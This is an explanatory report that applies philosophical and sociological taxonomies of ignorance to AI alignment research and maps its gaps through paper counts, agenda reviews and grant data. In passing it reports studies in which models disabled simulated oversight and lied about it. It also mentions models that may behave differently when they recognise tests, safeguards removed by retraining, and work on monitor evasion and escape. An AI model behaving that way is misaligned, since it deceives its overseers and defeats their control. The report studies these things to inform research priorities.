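# Kinds of ignorance in AI alignment research: which dominate, and how to map them

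## What is ignorance, and what kinds of it are there?

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The problem arises from how people build these systems. To build a large language model (the kind of program behind today's chatbots and software agents), engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and let an automatic procedure change them until the network's output scores well on examples and rewards, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The resulting network usually does roughly what its makers wanted. But nobody can simply read from the numbers what it will do in a situation unlike its training, and it can score well for reasons its makers never had in mind.

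Researchers work on this through several agendas, or bodies of work, each with its own problem, methods and theory of how the results would help. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a trained network to find out how it produces its outputs. In alignment training, developers use examples, ratings and written principles to shape how a model behaves, for instance so that it refuses dangerous requests. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. All of these agendas start from something that somebody does not know, and people in the field tend to call all of these unknowns "open problems". Sociologists and philosophers who study ignorance make finer distinctions, some of which change what one should do about a problem.

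### A definition with a judge in it

Michael Smithson, a psychologist at the Australian National University, has written about ignorance since the 1980s. In *Ignorance*, he defines one party, A, as ignorant from the viewpoint of another, B, when A "fails to agree with or show awareness of ideas" that B considers valid or possibly valid. This definition covers people who hold a wrong idea as well as people who have no idea at all. A and B can be the same person, as when someone admits to not knowing. The definition does not specify whether B thinks A ought to know.

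Oddly, whether someone is ignorant here depends on B, the judge. Suppose a company discovers that one of its training methods stops working on its largest models and keeps the result to itself, as companies do with some findings. The company would consider outside researchers who still rely on the method ignorant, but those researchers would disagree, because as far as they know the method works. Whether "the field" knows the method's limits depends on who counts as the field, so two people who disagree about the state of alignment research may only be thinking of different groups.

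Smithson does not require B to be right, so the outsiders would still be ignorant from the company's viewpoint even if it had botched its experiment. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt's *On Knowing What One Does Not Know* (2020) is stricter. Under its definition, a person is ignorant with regard to a question only if the question has a correct answer and the person does not know it. Wilholt also thinks it more helpful to picture ignorance as a set of questions than as a set of unknown facts, since anyone can point to a question, but nobody can point to a particular missing fact without already knowing it. In this report, a gap is a stated question that a stated group of people cannot answer correctly. This definition takes the group from Smithson, and the question and the correct answer from Wilholt.

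### Error and irrelevance

Smithson's 1989 taxonomy of ignorance has two main branches, error and irrelevance. Error is the state of having wrong or incomplete ideas. Irrelevance is the act of ignoring something because people think they do not need to know it, do not want to, or should not. Bammer and Smithson (2008), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, describe the branches as two ways of treating something that does not fit one's picture of the world. People can accommodate it, often just by admitting ignorance, or dismiss it as irrelevant.

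Smithson was not writing about AI, so the alignment examples below are not his. Some are invented, and one or two could reasonably go in another branch.

Error divides into distortion and incompleteness, and distortion is either confusion or inaccuracy. Confusion is taking one thing for another, as when someone tries to write on paper with a tablet's stylus. A researcher who takes a model's written explanation of its answer for a record of how the network reached that answer may be making this mistake. Inaccuracy is getting the amount wrong, as when Smithson believes there is $50 in his wallet and there is $20. If testers estimate that a model complies with one in ten thousand harmful requests, but in ordinary use it complies with one in a thousand, their estimate is inaccurate. Bammer and Smithson remark that in intelligence work the two forms are often so entangled that separating them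 does not help much. The same is probably true of AI evaluations. For example, a test of honesty that partly measures politeness confuses the two traits and so gives an inaccurate score for honesty.

Incompleteness also has two forms, absence and uncertainty. Absence means that the information is missing. For example, nobody has data on how a training method performs on a model more capable than any yet built. Uncertainty means that people have only part of the information, and Smithson divides it into three kinds.

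Probability is uncertainty about whether something is true or will happen, such as whether the next model from a given developer will try to deceive its testers. Ambiguity is uncertainty between distinct possibilities. Smithson's example is a friend who says the food is "hot", which could refer to temperature or to spice. "The model is aligned" is also ambiguous. One speaker may mean that it follows instructions, another that it does what the user would want on reflection, and a model can do one without the other. Vagueness concerns a range on some scale, and Bammer and Smithson divide it into fuzziness and non-specificity. The boundary between persuasion and manipulation is fuzzy, because one shades into the other. "Near Sydney" is non-specific, because it could mean three minutes away or three hours, and a developer's promise of "adequate" safeguards is about as non-specific. Drawing on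 a colleague's account of politics, they add that non-specific goals are useful to politicians because nobody can show that the goals were missed.

These sub-kinds call for different work. Experiments can make a probability estimate more precise, but resolving an ambiguity requires agreeing on what the words mean. A research group that runs more tests to find out whether a model is "really aligned" may be spending money on tests when the problem is one of definition.

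Smithson later added uncertainty from conflicting information. For example, two teams might study the same model, and one might conclude that it deceived its users on purpose while the other concludes that the experiment produced the effect. An onlooker then has plenty of information, but it conflicts. Smithson and other researchers found that people often regard this kind of uncertainty as worse than other unknowns, especially when experts disagree. This is some reason to be cautious about how alarming such disputes feel, since expert disagreement may worry an audience more than an equally large uncertainty that all the experts share.

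On the other branch, irrelevance, Smithson distinguishes untopicality, taboo and undecidability.

Untopical matters are those that people feel no need to know about. Most people can usually do without knowing the distance from the Earth to the sun. A team that works on making models follow instructions may treat those models' effect on employment as somebody else's subject. This is not necessarily a problem. Smithson observes in *Four things everyone should know about ignorance* that specialised knowledge is coordinated ignorance, in which each specialist can safely not know what another specialist covers. The arrangement fails when no specialist covers a subject.

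Taboo matters are those that people must not know or even ask about. Sometimes an authority enforces the taboo, as with classified military information, and sometimes custom does, as with privacy. An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement about unreleased models accepts a formal taboo. An engineer faces an informal one, which is much harder for an outsider to detect, when he or she senses that colleagues would rather not discuss whether the company should build its next model at all.

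Undecidable matters are those that nobody could determine to be true or false, even in principle. Smithson's example is the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false." The closest case in alignment is whether an arbitrary program will ever take a given action. By a classical result in the theory of computation, no single procedure can answer this for every program. The liar sentence has no correct truth value, so by Wilholt's test, not knowing it is not ignorance. Any particular program, however, either takes the action or does not, and we lack a general method of finding out which.

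Bammer and Smithson also use "undecidability" in a second sense, for settings where truth is largely irrelevant. A court finds facts in order to reach a decision, and whether its findings match what happened is almost incidental. A committee that must decide by Friday whether a model is safe enough to release is in a similar position. It will record a finding that people can easily mistake for knowledge later. From here on, "undecidability" is used only in the first sense, for what no method could settle.

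### Whether anyone has noticed

The best-known terms for ignorance, "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", are not in Smithson's tree. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, used them alongside "known knowns" in February 2002, when he answered a question about missing evidence on Iraq. The terms were much older. Wehling, in *Why Science Does Not Know*, a history of the study of scientific ignorance, writes that the philosopher Ann Kerwin most probably coined "unknown unknowns" in 1993, but an American general, William Bunker, had used it about weapons development in 1968.

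Kerwin does deserve credit for the fuller scheme. Her map of ignorance, which *Taxonomies of the unknown* dates to about 1983, has six regions, and she set them out in *None too solid*, a 1993 paper on medical ignorance:

- known unknowns, the things we know we do not know;
- unknown unknowns, the things we do not know we do not know;
- errors, the things we think we know but do not;
- unknown knowns, or tacit knowledge, the things we do not know we know;
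- taboos, or forbidden knowledge;
- denials, the things too painful to know.

Bammer and Smithson adapt part of this into a two-by-two matrix. One axis is whether people know something, and the other is whether they are aware of knowing or not knowing it. Rumsfeld left out tacit knowledge, which people have without being aware of it. The usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. Bammer and Smithson's example of an unknown unknown is medicine before HIV/AIDS, when many people believed that communicable diseases were under control and it had not occurred to them that they were ignorant of how new viruses emerge.

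The matrix sorts ignorance by whether people are aware of it, while Smithson's tree sorts it by kind. Kerwin's list mixes the two, since "known unknown" describes awareness and "taboo" describes a kind. People may be conscious of avoiding a taboo subject, or they may no longer think of it at all. It is cleaner to treat kind and awareness as separate dimensions and classify each case of ignorance by both.

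| Kind of ignorance | People in the group are aware of the gap | Nobody in the group has noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Evaluators know that a test flatters the model, but not by how much | Evaluators take the score at face value |
| Incompleteness | Interpretability researchers can name a behaviour that they cannot explain | A model has an ability that no one has thought of testing |
| Untopicality | A team writes down which questions it leaves to others | A question falls between two agendas and appears on neither list |
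| Taboo | Staff know which subject to avoid | Newcomers never learn that anyone wanted to ask |
| Undecidability | Researchers have a proof that no general method exists | A team goes on looking for one |

The cell for distortion that people are aware of includes cases where they know that an instrument is biased but don't know the right correction. A good deal of careful measurement happens under these conditions.

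Awareness is more complicated than two columns suggest. Wilholt sets five conditions for conscious ignorance, his term for what we know we do not know: (1) the person is aware of the question and can understand it, (2) she does not know a correct answer, (3) a correct answer exists, (4) she believes that she does not know it, and (5) she believes that one exists. Columbus asked how far Japan lies from the Canary Islands, and the true distance was almost five times his figure. He did not meet condition 4, because he thought he had the answer. Newton could ask how light waves are propagated, but he did not meet condition 5, because he thought there was nothing to find out. People in the Stone Age did not meet even condition 1 for questions about clouds and the world's climate.

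People can be unaware of a gap in at least three ways, and each needs a different remedy. Someone has to think of the question, show that the accepted answer is wrong, or persuade people that a question they have dismissed makes sense. An alignment researcher who trusts a bad test is in Columbus's position. One who dismisses talk of a model's "goals" as meaningless may be in Newton's, or may be right. If the question has no correct answer, condition 3 fails, and there is no ignorance to remove.

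The distinction also resolves a familiar paradox. Sociologists often assert that ignorance grows along with knowledge, because every answer raises new questions. Wilholt replies that only conscious ignorance grows this way. When climate scientists discovered that there was something to ask about clouds, they became aware of ignorance that already existed. A growing list of open problems in alignment is therefore not, by itself, evidence that researchers understand less than they did.

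### What could be removed

Some of the gaps that people are aware of look closable, and others do not. The sociologist Matthias Gross has terms for this, though accounts of his usage conflict. In Smithson's summary, "nonknowledge" is ignorance specified well enough that people could in principle remove it, and "negative knowledge" (a term from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina) is knowledge of what we cannot know. For example, Smithson knows he will never find out what his father would have thought of his career, because his father died when Smithson was eleven. The course notes *Ignorance, nonknowledge and Uncertainty* (2013) reproduce a table from Gross's 2010 book that defines the terms differently. In the table, both terms refer to what people know to be missing, but people take nonknowledge into account in their plans and consider negative knowledge unimportant or even dangerous.

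Claiming that something cannot be found out is different from deciding that it is not worth finding out. A group that confuses the two can make its own lack of interest look like a limit on what can be known. This report therefore calls a gap "reducible" if feasible research would close or narrow it, however important anyone thinks it is, and uses "undecidability" only where no method could succeed. Gross uses "nescience" for ignorance that nobody suspects, which is what makes a complete surprise possible.

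In *The unknown in process* (2007), Gross also objects to tree-shaped taxonomies in general because they leave out how one type of unknown turns into another. This is a fair criticism of Smithson's tree. A question no one has thought of becomes a known unknown once somebody asks it. It may then become an untopical matter when a team decides not to pursue it, and a research project years later. The branches are best read as states that a gap in knowledge can be in at a given time, for a given group.

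### Where ignorance comes from

The third dimension is the cause of the ignorance. The historian Robert Proctor gives two examples in the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008). Few people know that the biggest building in the world is a semi-secret uranium plant in southern Ohio, and few know much about the origin of life. Both are cases of missing information, but they have different causes. The plant is obscure because a government wanted it to be, whereas the origin of life is hard to study. A research grant would help only with the second.

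Proctor popularised the name "agnotology" for the study of how ignorance comes about, though he and Galison note that the word also refers to the production of ignorance itself. He distinguishes three origins. Ignorance can be a native state, in which nobody has yet looked into something. It can follow from selective choice, since looking at one thing means neglecting another. For example, European traders brought quinine home from the colonies but not the plants that women there used to end pregnancies, possibly without anyone deciding to leave them behind. Or it can be a deliberate ploy. From the 1950s, American cigarette makers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, very little of it about smoking, so that they could claim to be studying the problem while the public stayed unsure. Wehling finds that scholars of agnotology have concentrated almost entirely on deliberate ploys,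 mostly by large companies, so their case studies are a poor guide to how common the other origins are.

The sociologists David Hess, Scott Frickel and others use "undone science" to mean unfunded, unfinished or ignored research that social movements and civil society groups consider broadly useful. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes a dispute over chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes. Industry and regulators wanted to assess the substances one at a time. Their opponents answered that no one could ever finish assessing tens of thousands of compounds, and that chemists should be developing alternatives to chlorine. Smithson's point about the judge applies here too, since Frickel and colleagues remark that the same undone research can be nonknowledge to a social movement and negative knowledge to an industrial elite.

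Strategic ignorance is the use of not knowing as a resource, for example to escape blame or a duty to act. The sociologist Linsey McGoey has done most to develop the concept. According to *Beyond evidence versus truthiness*, she borrows Michel Foucault's idea that power produces things as well as repressing them. On this view, people can make and use ignorance, and it is not always just a lack of knowledge. The tobacco companies knew a good deal and kept others ignorant, but strategic ignorance also includes keeping oneself ignorant, as when a developer skips a test because a bad result would delay a release.

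People also create ignorance by making new systems. Wehling recounts that the philosopher Jerome Ravetz called this "man-made ignorance", meaning a lack of necessary knowledge about systems that exist only because people created them. For example, chemists first made chlorofluorocarbons at the end of the 1920s, and the risk assessments of the time did not consider that the gases might rise to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. A trained neural network fits Ravetz's description unusually well. Before anyone trained it, it had no inner workings to ask about, so Wilholt's point about clouds does not apply. Developers who release a new model increase both what people do not know and what they know they do not know.

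## What does alignment research study, and what does it leave out?

Knowing what alignment researchers work on helps show which kinds of ignorance are common in the field. Nobody can list everything a field does not know, but people can count its papers, projects and grants and see which topics have few. Several people did this in 2025 and 2026. Most counted work on "AI safety", which is broader than alignment and includes, for example, stopping criminals from misusing a model that does exactly what its user asks.

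### Papers at the big conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Three of the largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2026 a team classified all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019. The total excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, and general capabilities. They then used it to assign each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains.

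The safety class contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. Its share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers), with the steepest increase between 2023 and 2024. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the totals for all eight years mostly describe the last two.

Four subdomains make up about 73% of the safety papers. Interpretability has 657 and alignment training has 457. Adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to make them fail, has 298. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. Some subdomains have far fewer. Scheming and deception, where a model pretends to comply while pursuing some other aim, has 34. Control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers, has 9. AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have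 interests that matter morally, has 2.

A second count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences, including ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, and conferences on language processing and AI ethics. A language model first picked out 3,172 possible safety papers, including uncertain cases. A longer second reading then removed papers in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

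| Subdomain | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models whose work is hard to check) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
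| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of idealised agents) | 27 | 37 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |

The counts broadly agree on what is common and what is rare. That agreement is only limited reassurance, because both projects used DeepSeek models and almost the same four classes, so their results would tend to agree even where the instructions were odd. The counts still differ by a factor of five on dangerous-capability evaluations. Some of that difference may come from the 2026 papers, which only the three-conference count includes, and some from Silva's stricter second reading.

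The counts also give different histories. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's count, work on understanding models already made up more than half of all safety papers in 2020. The difference is probably because Silva classes the robustness of narrow image-recognition models as reliability and leaves it out of safety. The early numbers are also small, so changes in share can mislead. In Silva's figures, agent foundations went from six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282.

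Silva checked the labels by having a model from a different developer relabel samples. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all. They matched 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a real goal of the paper, but agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The totals are therefore less certain than the order of the subdomains.

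The definition of safety matters more than any of this. Silva compared the labels with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who count robustness, uncertainty and explanation as safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, only 27% were safety papers under Silva's definition. Most of the rest fell under reliability or general machine learning. Other definitions are wider still. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Who cares about trust?* puts the number of English-language articles on AI safety at roughly 30,000 over five years. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) found 1,178 papers on risk and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities.

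A narrow definition can also create the appearance of a gap. Silva examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. But Silva's rules classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so the definition explains some of this absence, as Silva acknowledges. Among the ethics papers, 77 name Black communities. In the previous section's terms, the subject is untopical for safety researchers but not for ethics researchers. The division is still not harmless. Silva points out that several papers on safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, found that the measures harm speakers of African American English, and that these papers also present the problem as one of ethics.

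Findings about the kinds of evidence researchers use depend less on where one draws the line between topics. About 94% of Silva's safety papers rely on automated metrics. Only 1.1% include a study of people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audit a system. At least at these conferences, safety researchers publish far more about how models score than about what happens when people use them.

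A count can also miss a topic because the list of subdomains has no place for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement, lists "downstream impact assessment" and "secure evaluation infrastructure" among its priorities, but neither is among the 17 subdomains of the three-conference count. A paper on either topic would end up under another heading or outside the safety class, and readers couldn't tell this from the totals.

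### One year of work, agenda by agenda

Much alignment research never appears at a conference and is instead published in preprints, company reports and blog posts. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) includes these sources as well as conference papers. It sorts about 800 links, nearly all from December 2024 to November 2025, into roughly 70 agendas. Arb Research calls the review shallow because the reviewers are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

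The rare topics look much less rare in this review. Shallow Review's *Evals* (2025), the page on evaluations, lists 13 outputs on deception and 7 on scheming. That is 20 in a single year, compared with 34 conference papers over eight years. For control, the review lists 22 outputs, compared with 9 conference papers. Someone who looked only at conferences might conclude that hardly anyone works on control and fund it for that reason, even though the review shows a busy young agenda.

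Outputs range from short posts to long papers, and the review's list of 57 red-teaming outputs includes at least two works twice. Output counts also don't measure effort very well. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, mostly in the companies' own training teams, work on "iterative alignment", the repeated adjustment of a model's behaviour through training. The two entries with that name list 18 outputs in total. Red-teaming has about three times as many outputs, but an estimated staff of "100+".

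*Orthodox Problems* (2025) is the part of Shallow Review closest to a map of gaps. It counts the research agendas that address each of 13 core problems. Several of these problems concern a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
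| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Agents with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation | 8 |
| A confined AI could find a way to get itself out | 8 |
| An agent with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| Whatever prevents a catastrophe should also be fair to everyone | 4 |
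| Humans may be unable to take a full part in bargaining over values with a superintelligence | 3 |
| Minds like ours are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| The necessary plans may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

An agenda can count towards several problems, and the first three problems account for 79 of the 128 assignments. The numbers are the authors' best guesses about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, so they don't reliably show which problems the field neglects most. Twenty-nine agendas are assigned to wrongly generalised goals because they might one day help with that problem, whether or not they have made any progress on it.

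The zero needs even more care, because it reflects how the table was filled in at least as much as what researchers do. The 13 problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which a researcher known as davidad posted in 2023. For plans that are too complex to check, davidad proposes that people check a formal description of what the plan must achieve, and that software then prove that the plan meets it. The review lists an agenda called "Guaranteed-Safe AI" with almost exactly this aim, but does not assign it to this problem. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge claims too hard to check directly, is arguably relevant too.

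The number for "someone else may deploy first" is low for a different reason. The review leaves out policy, and Davidad's answer to that problem is a worldwide limit on computing power, enforced by monitoring.

The choice of problems also reflects one school of thought. The review's website calls the list "noncanonical" and one "orthodox" view of the field. Davidad wrote the list to explain how one research programme, Safeguarded AI, would deal with each problem if the programme proved feasible. None of the 13 problems is about whether today's tests measure what they are meant to measure, although the page on evaluations has more than 180 entries. Someone who studies the effects of chatbots on their users would write a different list and find zeros in other places.

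Shallow Review acknowledges most of these limits. It describes an attempt to include early and hard-to-describe work that mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for gaps, since the questions that nobody yet knows how to ask are the most likely to be missing. Shallow Review's *Methodology* reports that automated searches had "systematic omissions" even after a language model had helped to filter and sort the links, so the filtered links were checked again by hand. It also warns that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence that the work is irrelevant. The number of links grew from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, which Shallow Review attributes both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search.

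Some errors got past them. A reader from AE Studio, a company whose work the review covers under "Neglected Approaches", found that all three titles listed there were invented, though the links led to real work with other names. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist, with a placeholder for a web address. The reader suspected that a language model had made up the titles and could not say how many other entries had the same problem. The number of outputs in that entry was correct, so the errors may have had little effect on the counts. But a reader who trusted the critique would have believed that someone had already examined the approach and found it flawed. This is distortion in the earlier section's sense, introduced by a document meant to show people what the field knows.

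### Where the money goes

Grants may show what funders want researchers to produce, as opposed to the papers and projects they do produce. In 2026 a researcher compiled a dataset of 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as new organisations, publications and grants. The dataset comes with yearly counts of preprints (papers that authors post online, often before peer review) in 23 research directions. The grants listed with a recipient and an amount total about $764 million.

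Money and attention often diverge in this dataset. To measure by how much, the compiler worked out the average number of preprints per grant dollar across the field and used it to predict how many preprints each direction "should" have:

attention ratio = actual preprints ÷ (average preprints per dollar × grant dollars for the direction)

A ratio of 1 means that a direction has as many preprints as its grants would predict. Interpretability has a ratio of about 37, because the compiler could assign only $1.04 million in grants to it, while the number of preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Governance, scalable oversight and agent foundations have ratios below 1, with fewer preprints than their grants would predict.

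The ratio counts only grants, so it doesn't show that interpretability is short of money. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for their own interpretability teams. Investors also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, which the compiler kept separate because investors expect a return. Adding that investment to the grants, while leaving the field's average unchanged, would lower the ratio from 37 to about 0.75, making interpretability look slightly overfunded rather than extremely underfunded.

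Evaluations are a similar case. They had no itemised grants before 2024 and then received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. More than half of this is the multi-year budgets of the Canadian and Australian government safety institutes, which the compiler counted entirely as evaluation funding. The institutes may not have spent the money yet, and may not spend all of it on evaluations.

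The compiler warns that the number of events in a direction reflects how much was recorded rather than how much happened. 2024 and 2025 have especially many events because the compiler went back and added more from original sources, while much of the early history comes from retrospectives.

The preprint counts depend heavily on the search terms. Searching for "interpretability" alone brought in papers from almost every area of machine learning, and dropping that term cut the total severalfold. Conversely, agent foundations barely appears in the counts before 2024 because the work began before the name was in use. With duplicates removed, the count for 2025 was 3,813 safety preprints, about five times the 744 safety papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted that year.

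### What a low number can mean

If a topic still has few papers after a search in other places and under other names, there are at least five possible reasons, and each calls for a different response.

Researchers may have solved the problem. Reward modelling, which means training a system to predict which outputs people prefer, comes close to this. Its last event in the dataset is from 2017, but the work continued as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which developers use people's ratings to train a model. Preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and by then many people thought of it as ordinary engineering. A standard method can still have serious faults, though, and once it stops counting as safety research, it is less clear whose job it is to look for them.

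A topic may have few papers because it is new. Control had no worked-out agenda until about 2023, and papers take time to write and review. A low total alone is therefore not a sign of neglect. The trend is more useful, because a new topic should grow quickly if researchers find it promising. More funding may speed up that growth.

A neglected question may have no general answer. For example, no general method can predict what every program will do. Before paying for research on a neglected question, a funder should check whether someone has already proved that it can't be answered in general. If so, the useful work may be on a narrower version of the question.

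People may know the answer and keep it secret. The three-conference count includes only 3 papers on biorisk, the danger that AI could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. Researchers who test whether a model can help make a pathogen have good reasons not to publish the details, and a company may keep a useful training method from its competitors. In such cases a new research project may only repeat existing work, and sharing the answer with a few trusted people could take less effort.

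Finally, researchers may have ignored the question, perhaps because no funder wants to pay for it, every team thinks it belongs to another field, or raising it would hurt someone's career. This explanation takes the most work to establish, though people tend to jump to it when they see a low number. It requires showing that the question is open, that somebody could make progress on it, and that the people who could are not already working on it in private.

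Several of these reasons can apply at once. Nobody has solved AI welfare, but the other four reasons could all help explain why it has only 2 conference papers. Research on it is recent. Some philosophers doubt that any test could settle whether a machine has experiences. Anthropic has a model welfare team, which may know things it has not published. Many machine learning researchers may regard the subject as a matter for philosophers, who publish elsewhere.

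## Which open questions could more research answer, and which could it never answer?

Paper counts show what researchers work on, but researchers' own accounts are an easier way to find out what they know they do not know. One of the fullest is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. Most of its chapters on risks and safeguards have a passage on "evidence gaps". Its evidence predates December 2025, and AI models have become much more capable since then, so its lists of open questions are now more useful than its statements about what models can do.

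### Six questions without answers

Bengio and colleagues do not use Smithson's categories, so the sorting below is not theirs, and neither are most of the proposed studies.

Data are missing on how often AI agents fail in ordinary use and whether they fail together. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human supervision. Tests of agents' reliability are few and follow no common standard, and some faults, such as relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use. There is also little evidence on whether agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Companies could supply some of the missing data by logging the failures of deployed agents in a shared format. A laboratory could test for shared mistakes by giving the same tasks to teams of agents that share one model and to teams that mix several, then comparing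 how often a whole team goes wrong.

In experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. A second gap is that nobody knows how likely more capable models are to do this unprompted, or whether it could lead to a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts think this is implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Researchers could repeat the experiments on each new generation of models, under ordinary instructions as well as extreme ones, and ask forecasters to predict the results in advance. That would show whether the tendency is growing and whose predictions to trust, provided the models don't behave differently because they recognise the test. These experiments would not give a precise probability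 for a catastrophe that has never happened.

"Aligned" is also ambiguous about whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". One of their examples is a user who asks how to weigh in when relatives disagree about euthanasia for a comatose uncle. People differ on what a good answer would be, so the same reply could suit the developer and offend the user's community. Evaluators could state whose intentions each test measures, and surveys could show how far the groups differ. But someone would still have to decide whose intentions should count, because no experiment can settle that.

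The point at which safeguards should become mandatory is vague. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess when a model is likely enough to undermine human control to justify them. Even an agreed threshold might be hard to apply, because a model's abilities may combine in ways that people do not yet understand. Researchers could measure how well models of increasing ability evade a monitor, testing each relevant skill alone and several together. If the success rate rises sharply at some level of ability, that level is a natural threshold. If it rises smoothly, legislators will have to pick a number, as they do with speed limits.

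Evidence conflicts on whether safeguards work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI reported that even versions of its gpt-oss models retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability. Other researchers have shown that retraining a model on harmful examples can disable its safeguards. Both findings could be true, since a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests may still lack the knowledge to fulfil them. Several independent teams could test this by attacking the same models on the same budget and reporting separately whether the refusals disappeared and what the models could then do.

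Experts also disagree about how much assurance they can get from interpretability or from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a condition. In a proof of concept, tools for analysing a language model's internal computation helped evaluators identify harmful behaviour. Other work has found that such tools can mislead people who use them incorrectly. In a larger trial, one team could hide flaws in many models and other teams could look for them, some with interpretability tools and some without. If the teams with tools found no more flaws than the others, that would weaken the case for relying on interpretability.

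### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide while these questions are open, a predicament Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change within months, but evidence about their effects takes longer to collect, and major laws usually take years. A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

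Rules based on computing power show how early action can go wrong. Some of these rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Training computation was a reasonable proxy for capability when developers improved models mainly by increasing it. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's results by using more computation each time it answers, which training thresholds don't count.

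Waiting makes sense only if useful evidence is likely to arrive in time. A regulator who waits a year might learn a good deal from logs about how agents fail, but will still not know whose intentions a model should follow. It also matters whether a decision can be reversed. A company that postpones releasing an open-weight model can still release it later, but it cannot recall the model once people have copied it. The same weak evidence therefore justifies more caution about releasing such a model than about one that stays on the company's own servers.

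A partial solution is to decide in advance what evidence would trigger which action. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and some of these frameworks commit the company to extra safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. The company can then prepare before it has to act. This only works if the threshold is sensible and tests can detect when a model crosses it.

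### Disagreement or unfamiliarity?

Bengio and colleagues attribute disputes over loss of control to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. More evidence could narrow these differences. But some experts may disagree because they have never come across the arguments, and they would need to read those arguments rather than see new experimental results.

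Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure this. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, and fewer than a tenth worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. They then rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth, for comparison, was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

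The best-known result concerns instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of experts had heard of it. The detailed results do not support this. They show that 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% knew a little about it or more. The share who had never heard of the concept or had only heard of it was 58% for scalable oversight and 33% for the alignment problem itself.

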